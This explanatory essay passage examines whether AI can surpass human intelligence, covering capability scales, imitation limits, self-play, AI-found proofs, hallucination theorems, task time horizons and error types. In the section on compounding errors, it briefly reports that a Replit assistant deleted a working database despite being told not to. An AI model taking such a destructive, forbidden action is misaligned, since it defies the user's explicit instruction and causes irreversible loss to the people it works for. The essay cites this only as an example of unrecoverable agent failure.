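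Even the deep explanation would not give us a scale for both machines and people. Among children of different ages, the taller ones tend to know more words because they are older and have read more, but height is a poor guide to which of two adults has the larger vocabulary. Newer AI models are likewise better than older ones at almost everything, and Epoch AI warns that this raises the correlations between scores when a test covers models released over many years. Krakauer adds that the models are not independent, because companies train them on overlapping text and try to improve their scores on well-known tests.

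The common factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer found that, on four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when models specialised in long reasoning appeared. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so one unusual model could have caused much of the difference.

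A scale made for AI models doesn't work well for people. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer graduate-level science questions that most adults couldn't, but it did far worse than the average person on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The index ranks all its tests in a single order of difficulty, which can't be right for both o3 and most people, because the puzzles were harder than the science questions for o3 but are easier for most people.

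The size of a step on the index is also partly a matter of convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130. The choice of scale can therefore determine whether growth looks steady or exponential, as it can with chess ratings. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues avoids this problem because it multiplies the points gained from better algorithms by the research productivity gained per point, so the size of a point cancels out. Claims about speed are easier to test when they are stated in months, costs or numbers of experiments.

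### Being better at everything

The claim that machines will surpass us does not require a single scale of intelligence. The computer scientist Ed Felten explained why in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of these skills, and so is a vastly better centre fielder no matter how much throwing counts compared with running.

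Suppose that three systems have taken tests in five tasks:

| Task | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 60 | 97 |
| Programming | 90 | 65 | 92 |
| Recalling facts | 85 | 70 | 90 |
| Understanding what people want | 40 | 75 | 80 |
| Coping with unfamiliar situations | 30 | 80 | 85 |
| Average with equal weights | 68 | 70 | 88.8 |
| Average if mathematics and programming count double | 75 | 67.9 | 90.4 |

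B beats A when all the tasks count equally, but A moves ahead once mathematics and programming each count for about 17% more than each of the other tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about this pair, because it is hard to see what would make either set of weights correct.

C comes first under any weights. It leads A by at least 2 points and B by at least 5 on every test, so its weighted average must lead theirs by at least as much. Stretching or squeezing the marks on any test without changing their order would also leave C ahead on all five. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept some comparisons of this kind, since they say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

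A reader of Felten's post objected that we know which skills make a good centre fielder but not which skills make up intelligence. This matters less if we compare results on tasks, such as diagnosing patients or proving theorems, because we can do that without a theory of the underlying skills.

However, Felten's argument works only for a restricted set of tasks, such as those that people care about. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is better than another across every task a computer could pose. If two agents ever behave differently, some environment leads them both to the point where they differ, then rewards the first one's choice forever and gives the second nothing. Even a weak agent can therefore beat a strong one in an environment that rewards only what the weak agent would do.

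A machine like C might still be impossible to build. Kelly compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably and none very well. The Intrinsic Perspective likewise compares superintelligence to an organism that one can define but nobody could make, one that withstands heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents, multiplies faster than any microbe and hunts better than a pack of orcas. The essay also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, by which an algorithm that does better on some problems must do worse on others, but concedes that these count every possible problem regardless of how likely it is to arise.

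Trade-offs of this kind limit only a system that is already close to the best possible. A reader of the essay replied that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that we might be far from the point where every gain requires a loss elsewhere. The essay was published in 2017, and a note was added later that single AI systems now do well at many tasks. Its author expects to see human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

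A machine may outperform people at nearly every task and still do worse at some. If it scores 30 points higher than a person on every task but one, and 30 points lower on that one, the person has the higher weighted average only if that task carries more than half of the total weight. For most purposes, such a machine would clearly be more capable. But an average is the wrong way to combine scores for work that depends on every part going well, such as surgery, where brilliance at everything else doesn't make up for being unable to tell when a patient is bleeding.

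If machine intelligence continues to have many dimensions, Felten expects machines to surpass people on more and more of them, with no single moment when they overtake us.

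## Does learning from people hold machines near the human level?

Today's AI models learn largely by imitating text that people wrote. A model that can only imitate might overtake the average person in one subject after another and then get stuck near the best human work in each, because it would have nothing better to copy. Some sceptics add that human intelligence is the only general intelligence anyone has seen, so predictions about anything beyond it are guesswork.

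People who say that humans are the only model we have may be warning against generalising from one example. They may also mean that a machine would have to copy the brain, or that a machine trained on human writing will inherit our concepts and mistakes. The evidence is different for each claim.

### Generalising from one example

Human intelligence shows that general intelligence is possible, but is little help in judging how far it can go. Similarly, someone who had only ever seen a penguin would know that birds exist, but not whether any of them can fly. Having only one example makes detailed predictions about superintelligence less believable. It is also no reason to expect a ceiling at the human level, since that would be generalising from the same example.

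Humans are only one example, but knowing how they evolved makes the example more informative. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that people are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because our ancestors started one soon (by evolution's standards) after they became clever enough. If he is right, it would be a strange coincidence if the human level were also near the top. But engineers can't use his argument to work out how to build anything more intelligent.

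AI models are all closely related, so they provide few independent examples. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) points out that modern models learned from the web, either directly or from the output of other models. Researchers therefore cannot easily tell which of the models' behaviors come from human language and culture in general and which come from the web in particular.

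### Whether a machine must copy the brain

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is impossible. They think building it would require software that emulates the human brain, and therefore a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and they say nobody can write equations that predict complex systems accurately enough. If they are right, superintelligence is impossible too.

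A system is complex in their sense partly because its distant past still affects what it does. The next remark in a conversation, for example, may depend on something one of the speakers said years ago. A statistical model that uses only the last few steps, or only averages over thousands of other conversations, will miss such links.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that intelligence does not require emulation. Emulating a system means going through the same steps, while simulating it means only getting the same results. For example, two people can sort a pack of cards by different methods and end up with the same order. Rapaport, an AI researcher, says that many of his colleagues, if not most, want only the results.

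Rapaport also asks why the model has to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are far less reliable than that. Rapaport thinks the important question is whether self-driving cars would have fewer serious accidents in total, even if some were of kinds that people never have.

His last objection is that Landgrebe and Smith have ruled out only the kinds of mathematics we know, and somebody might invent another. This is the weakest of his three objections, because the mere possibility of new mathematics is no reason to expect human-level AI. But the other two are enough without it. Stockfish plays chess far better than any human champion, and its developers built it without modelling a champion's brain.

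Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that mastering language is necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and that no source exists from which adequate training material could be sampled. Language models have since learned from samples of text to converse, translate and write programs. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that this falls short of mastery. If they are right, machines will stay below the human level, so their argument cannot explain why machines would reach that level and then stop.

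### The abstraction barrier

Of the versions of this objection, the abstraction barrier fits today's AI best. It comes from Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors on Google DeepMind's report on superintelligence. The voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, and somebody has to decide which count as a 1 and which as a 0. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that all computation depends in this way on a "mapmaker", a conscious being who divides the physical world into meaningful symbols. He concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce consciousness.

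Lerchner's conclusion is about conscious experience. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends him, stresses that he is arguing against the idea that AI models could be conscious. An unconscious machine might still make discoveries, so his paper does not settle what machines can do.

Genewein and colleagues apply the idea to ability. Today's models are very good at absorbing and recombining concepts that people have already put into words, but they may have no way to get a concept such as force or causality from raw observations, as people once did. If so, the models' rapidly rising test scores show how quickly they are mastering what people already understand, and progress should slow when they reach the limits of that understanding.

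To illustrate this, the researchers imagine training a modern model on as much text as usual, but with all of it reflecting scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it "highly improbable" that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right about the model, but no person could have done it either. Newton published his theory of gravity 228 years before general relativity appeared in 1915, and many people contributed ideas and measurements in between. A fairer test would give a large population of models a long time to think and a laboratory to work in. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that our present understanding took a society-wide effort over millennia, and that a large group of AI systems might outdo people even if each member had reached the barrier.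 Having to test new concepts by experiment would slow machines down but would not hold them at the human level.

Another version of the objection concerns how scientists arrive at new ideas. If rain wets streets and it is raining, one can deduce that the street is wet. After seeing wet streets on fifty rainy days, one can infer by induction that rain wets streets. Seeing a wet street and guessing that it has rained is what philosophers call abduction. The guess could be wrong, because a pipe may have burst. In science, the right guess sometimes requires giving up a rule that everyone had accepted, and *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) treats this as the point where genuine abduction begins. It compares its argument to a similar one by Zahavy, who argues in *LLMs Can't Jump* that language models use the words of physics without the bodily experience that gives those words meaning. As a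 remedy, Zahavy suggests training AI in simulated worlds where it can act and see what happens. On his account, the limit comes from how companies train present models and might not last.

### Models that have read only old texts

Demis Hassabis has proposed a practical version of the thought experiment. Engineers would train an AI on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said in 2025 that the AI of the time would clearly fail this test. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) suggests a similar test with special relativity and a cutoff of 1905.

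Several groups have begun to build such models. The largest that Levine and colleagues know of is their own, talkie, which has 13 billion connection weights. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same design on data from the web.

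Levine and colleagues also tested the models on Python, a programming language invented about sixty years after talkie's cutoff. They showed talkie and other models like it a few example programs and gave each model 100 attempts at every new problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than the modern ones, though they slowly improved with size. They solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie saw a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It could not have learned where to make that one-character change from text written by 1930. The researchers think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions.

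Another way to test these models is to measure how much later text surprises them. A model that predicts text well needs fewer bits to encode it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares the bits each model needs for text from before and after its cutoff:

| Model | Cutoff | Weights | Extra bits for later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 19% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 40% |
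| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 30% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 (a modern model) | 2023 | 8 billion | 42% |

All the models predicted later text less well than earlier text, but the drop was no larger for the models trained on old text than for the modern one. The percentages are only roughly comparable, because each model has a different cutoff between earlier and later text. They also measure how well a model predicts what people went on to write, not whether it can invent something.

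*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) gives an example of inherited concepts. A language model trained on Classical Chinese explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin in terms of the ritual jade of the Zhou dynasty. Its answers were grammatically flawless but completely wrong. A Qing scholar who saw these words without explanation might have guessed just as badly, although he could have admitted that he didn't know.

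None of these models is a good test of the barrier yet. Later knowledge has leaked into their training data. Talkie has picked up some information about the United Nations, which did not exist until 1945. If it described a Turing machine, its makers would first have to rule out that its training data had included a description of one. They also used a modern Claude model to grade its answers when training it to hold a conversation, and this may have passed on modern habits. The old texts are also hard to use. When Levine and colleagues trained models on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages, the models learned only 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

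The models are also much weaker than the leading ones, so their failure to discover relativity would be weak evidence that stronger models would fail too. Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect enough old text to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT, which is far behind the AI systems of 2026.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests a test that doesn't rely on history, in which AI systems try to discover the hidden laws of artificial worlds. If they succeeded there but found nothing comparable in the real world, the undiscovered laws of physics might be too complicated or too hard to test, for people as well as machines. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses artificial worlds to test more routine work, such as finding a regularity, stating it so that others can apply it,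 and making predictions from it.

### How imitators can outdo their teachers

Even a model that only imitates people can do better than any of them. Suppose three judges each get 70% of cases right and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so a majority vote is right in 78.4%. With eleven such judges, it is right in about 92%. A model that has learned from many people can do something similar by giving the answer most of them would give.

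Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a chess model can outplay the people it learned from. They trained a model on online games between players rated no higher than 1000. When the model always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at about 1500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often better than what any one of them would reliably play. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them in the same way. The researchers think this is because stronger players' games are less varied, which leaves fewer individual mistakes to cancel out.

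Voting reduces accuracy when most people are wrong. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. A model that averaged the views of astronomers in 1500 would have been very confident that the Sun went round the Earth. Averaging can make a machine more accurate than its individual teachers, but it can't correct an error that nearly all of them share or supply an idea that none of them had.

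### Learning without teachers

A machine can also learn from the results of its own actions. AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that beat its predecessor in 89 games out of 100, never studied human games, and neither did the later AlphaZero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, knew only the rules and played millions of games against itself.

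The researchers also trained a network to imitate expert human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences people had worked out over centuries, and later came to prefer some that people had not known. In Go at least, human examples were unnecessary, and imitating them too closely would have been a handicap.

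Some evidence suggests that self-play leads to new concepts as well as better moves. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes work by Schut and colleagues, who searched inside AlphaZero for chess concepts that people did not already have, then taught the ones they found to four top grandmasters. This is a counterexample to the idea that an unconscious program can never form a useful concept of its own, unless "concept" means something only a conscious being can have.

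AlphaZero is weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier itself, which concerns machines trained on human ideas and the messy data of the real world. People gave AlphaZero the board, the pieces and the definition of winning, but someone trying to discover a law of physics has to work out which features of the world matter.

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

A language model that only repeated its training text could never discover anything. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) analyses this limit using Good–Turing estimation. If 50 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 5% chance that the next bird will be of a species new to her. In the same way, the number of facts that appear only once in a model's training data helps estimate how much the data is missing. Any discovery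 lies outside the data, but so do a vast number of falsehoods, and the paper finds no clean boundary between them. A model that goes beyond its training data therefore needs some way to find out which of its guesses are right.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a model's answers. Companies use reinforcement learning in these subjects. They let a model attempt many problems, score its answers automatically, and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. Genewein and colleagues say that over the past year this training has begun to use at least as much computing as training models to imitate text. The more a model learns this way, the smaller the share of its learning that comes from people.

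In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only brings out ones it already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with many attempts the original models caught up and eventually solved more problems. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training might raise its success rate on a single attempt to 60%, but the model could already find the solution before training.

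In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues trained a model for longer and on a wider variety of tasks, and reported that it could then solve some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. The two findings are compatible, since short training on familiar problems may mostly sharpen existing abilities while longer training adds to them.

The distinction also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 99% a step, it will complete the proof more than a third of the time. Yue and colleagues could say that the model had learned nothing new about any single step, but it could now prove theorems that had been practically out of its reach.

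### What AI had discovered by late 2026

The best-known result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by an internal AI system, that a smooth flow can break down in this way.

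According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, about a century of continuous work in total, and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The proof describes a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while the total energy of the fluid stays finite. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a result about the "forced" equations, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the prize problem allows a smooth force of this kind.

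The proof is probably correct. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved on the day of the announcement, while International Business Times noted that the proof had not been independently verified or accepted by the Clay Institute. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof to be technically correct. The lack of acceptance by the institute doesn't indicate doubt, because its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

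It is less clear how much of the solution was new. Human mathematicians were already closing in on the problem, and the Fields Medal winner Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next of the seven prize problems to be solved. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that two researchers, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had solved a related problem, but their result turned out to concern a different set of equations. There were also rumours about where OpenAI's proof had come from. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company denied all the allegations.

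In October OpenAI published 722 more mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many have Lean proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the others could contain errors. A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem is true, as long as the formal statement matches the intended one, but it is not evidence that the theorem is important or that the proof contains a new idea.

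AI systems have also found new methods. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, runs the new versions and keeps those that score best. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). Genewein and colleagues count such systems as examples of AI finding solutions beyond its training data.

Biology offers fewer clear cases, partly because a computer can't check most biological claims. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, but it learned from shapes people had measured and solves a problem they had posed. Other AI systems run tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. Such a use could save lives, but it pairs a known drug with a known disease, and somebody still has to test it on patients.

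### New concepts or new combinations?

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. One combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as a good analogy does. Another explores an existing set of rules or ideas, for instance by composing a new piece in an established style. The third transforms the rules, as quantum theory did in physics and Cubism did in painting. Genewein and colleagues say that AI's achievements so far arguably belong mostly to the first two kinds. One example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts but followed the existing rules of Go.

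None of the results of 2026 clearly belongs to the third kind, although one that did might be hard to recognise. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. The proof may only combine known techniques in an enormous and clever way, or it may contain a new idea that nobody has yet put into words. Grandmasters could use AlphaZero's chess concepts only after researchers had developed a method for finding and teaching them, and nobody has done the same for this proof.

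It is hard to separate a new concept from a new combination of old ones, even in the standard example of special relativity. *The Industrialization of Research* argues that language models only recombine what they have read, while special relativity required physicists to abandon their framework. But *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* observes that Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, published decades earlier, already contained the seed of special relativity. If Einstein's achievement was partly to take an existing theory more seriously than others did, a machine that works from human ideas might be able to do something similar.

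A machine that could only recombine existing ideas could also discover a great deal. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites the economist Brian Arthur, who argues that new technology is largely made of existing components and principles in new arrangements. A thousand ideas can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and people have looked at very few of them. Most of these combinations are worthless, so the machine would need a way to find the good ones without much computation.

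Human ideas can also have consequences that the people who had them do not see or accept. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the example of general relativity. In 1917 Einstein found that his equations did not allow a static universe with matter in it, so he added a term to make one possible. Twelve years later, Edwin Hubble's observations showed that the universe was expanding, as the original equations had implied. A machine that had learned all its physics from Einstein could have predicted this before he believed it, by working through his equations without adding the term.

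## Would a smarter machine make fewer mistakes?

In 1917 Einstein probably understood gravity better than anyone else alive, but he wrongly thought the universe was static. A machine more able than any person could also be wrong quite often. People may expect otherwise because the machines they know best, such as calculators and cash machines, almost never get a sum wrong.

### Turing on infallible machines

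In a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Alan Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (Today in Science History, *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). He was answering an objection from mathematical logic. No machine can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, so a machine that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give no answer. A mathematician who got stuck would look for a new method, which might suggest that people will always be superior to machines. Turing replied that engineers could let the machine guess too. It would sometimes be wrong, but mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods, and we give them another chance.

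Three years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) distinguished two kinds of machine error. A machine makes an error of functioning when a faulty part causes it to depart from its design. It makes an error of conclusion when every part works but it produces a false statement. He thought a machine that drew general conclusions from examples, as scientists do, was bound to make errors of conclusion occasionally.

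Computers now make very few errors of functioning. A chip can carry out billions of operations a second for months without a noticeable fault. But when an AI system wrongly says that a medicine is safe, its chips have normally worked correctly, so their reliability is no reason to trust the answer.

### Guessing with limited information

Suppose that a set of symptoms comes from one disease in 70% of patients and from another in 30%, and that nothing a doctor can see distinguishes the two. The doctor will make the fewest mistakes by always diagnosing the more common disease, but will still be wrong for 30% of patients. A far more intelligent machine with the same information would also be wrong for 30%.

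The machine might still do better in practice. It could notice a clue every doctor had missed, suggest a blood test, or say it didn't know. Greater intelligence reduces the errors that come from bad reasoning or overlooked evidence, but it can't make up for a lack of evidence. Every finite mind has limited evidence and time to think, so it will get some questions wrong if it has to answer them all.

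### What the theorems on false statements prove

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) offer a proof that no language model can avoid them entirely. They number the models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question n instead differs from the answers of models 1 through n, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

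The proof is valid, but it defines the "correct answers" specifically to contradict the models. It shows that no model can be right in every imaginable world, but it doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong in ours. Even infinitely many errors can be a tiny share of all answers, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but only 1,000 among the first million whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states this position in its title. The proof would also apply to a person who learned only from examples, if a computer could in principle simulate that person, so it gives no reason to think machines are more fallible than we are.

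Two of its assumptions also matter in practice. The first is that the model learns the truth only from examples of questions and answers, and Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem does not cover a model that can consult a database or a calculator. The second is that the model answers questions. A model that refuses every question never hallucinates, but the argument applies again as soon as it answers one it has not seen in training.

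Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, say more about real models. They start from the observation that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Their result concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. In simplified form, it is

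error rate ≥ 2*m* − *v* − *δ*

Here *m* is the share of statements the model would misjudge if it had to sort an even mix of true and false ones, *v* is the ratio of a question's valid answers to its wrong ones, and *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the text it learned from. A question about somebody's birthday has 364 wrong dates, so *v* is tiny. Standard training also keeps *δ* small. If the model can sort claims about certain birthdays no better than chance, *m* is 0.5 and nearly all its statements about them will be false.

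A related result uses the Good–Turing idea that the share of facts seen only once indicates how much is missing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes that birthdays follow no pattern and that the training text has no errors. Real text has many errors, which would normally raise the model's error rate.

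*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, had no independent notion of truth. Under that version, a model that had learned from Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that was not in Wikipedia, so even a true discovery would count as an error.

Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that every model must hallucinate. A program could look up questions in a database, do sums with a calculator and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use for anything new. Turing described the same choice between a machine that sometimes gives no answer and one that sometimes gives a wrong answer.

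Greater ability helps with some of these errors but not others. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and counted one. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Reasoning could not have produced the right date, but a better model might have declined to answer.

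Models may guess partly because their makers reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guessed would outscore an otherwise identical one that gave that answer when unsure. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 90% sure, then giving one point for a right answer and taking off nine for a wrong one. Answering when 80% sure would lose a point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while answering when 95% sure would gain half a point. Companies could make that change without making their models more intelligent.

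### How small errors add up

As the example of the 100-step proof showed, a machine that seems almost perfect on short tasks can be hopeless on long ones. If any mistake ruins the task, these are its chances of completing it:

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, a machine has to make about a tenth as many mistakes per step. People will probably give more capable machines longer tasks, so failures may be about as common as before.

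But some mistakes can be fixed before they ruin a task. A programmer who makes a typing error usually finds it when the program fails to run. A machine that made a mistake in 1% of steps but caught and fixed nine out of ten would have an effective error rate of 0.1%, and would complete a 100-step task about 90% of the time. This works only if the damage can be undone. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a working database despite being told not to.

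### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI agents with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. It uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and computer security. Skilled professionals first attempt most of them, so that researchers know roughly how long each one takes a person. The researchers then fit a curve to an agent's results that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both refer to the time a person would need, and the agent is often several times faster.

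The gap between these two numbers is large:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older set of tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

The two rows aren't directly comparable, because the task sets differ and METR considers its current set unreliable above 16 hours. But in both, the agent could sometimes do tasks that would take a person hours, while it could dependably do only much shorter ones.

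In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length. He suggested that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task (measured in human time), just as a radioactive atom has a fixed chance of decaying in each minute. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. The 80% horizon should be

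ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

times as long, or about a third. For Opus 4.5 this would be about 93 minutes, more than three times the actual estimate.

Other models fall short too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced these horizons, reported 80% horizons between a quarter and a sixth as long as the 50% ones. Hamilton (2026) therefore tried a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure change over time. He compares this to human life, in which the risk of death is high in infancy and then very low for many years. In his version, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* is

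exp(−(*t*/*s*)<sup>*κ*</sup>)

where *s* sets the time scale. If *κ* is 1, the risk is constant, and if it is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for the best models lie between 0.6 and 0.9, which would make the 80% horizon between about 0.15 and 0.28 of the 50% one. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, has since dropped the constant rate.

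A risk of failure that falls during a task would make sense if agents often misunderstood the task at the start but did well once they had found the right approach. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the horizon data can't show that the risk falls, because differences between tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose an agent can never do 10% of tasks, whatever their length, and has a constant risk of failure on the rest. Its 80% horizon would be only 0.20 times its 50% horizon, even though its risk never fell during any task it could do. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by running the same tasks repeatedly.

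On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance on every task. Someone who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could rely on it for those, but they might be hard to identify in advance.

Reliability on tasks of a fixed length has been improving quickly. The 2025 paper found that 80% horizons were doubling every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207, so tasks that one model could do half the time would later fall within the 80% horizon of newer models. Much higher reliability is harder to assess. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, a model's 99% horizon is about 1/69 of its 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up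 to about 14 minutes. At the same pace of doubling, the 99% horizon would take about three and a half years to reach 16 hours, and longer if it is an even smaller fraction of the 50% horizon, as the measurements suggest.

These last figures are extrapolations. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Its tasks are also tidier than most real work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when researchers judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

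People aren't perfectly reliable on these tasks either. Hamilton estimates *κ* at about 0.37 for people, which would make a person's 80% horizon about a twentieth of their 50% horizon. Some of the human failures may come from people giving up, but people, like machines, can sometimes do much longer tasks than they can do reliably.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times and the right answer is A. If it chooses B every time, its error is systematic. If it chooses B, C and D about equally often, its error is mostly random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by dividing error into

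error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

where bias is the systematic part and variance the random part. They then worked out what share of the total was variance.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety. In every case, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their errors were. Harder questions tend to get longer answers, so they also compared different answers to the same question. Errors in the longer answers were still more random, although those answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

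As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion connection weights, they made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. The remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call that second trend noisy. In a separate experiment, small models imitated a mathematical procedure for finding a minimum, and systematic error fell faster than random error as the models grew. The researchers suggest that a model learns the right goal sooner than it learns to pursue it consistently over many steps.

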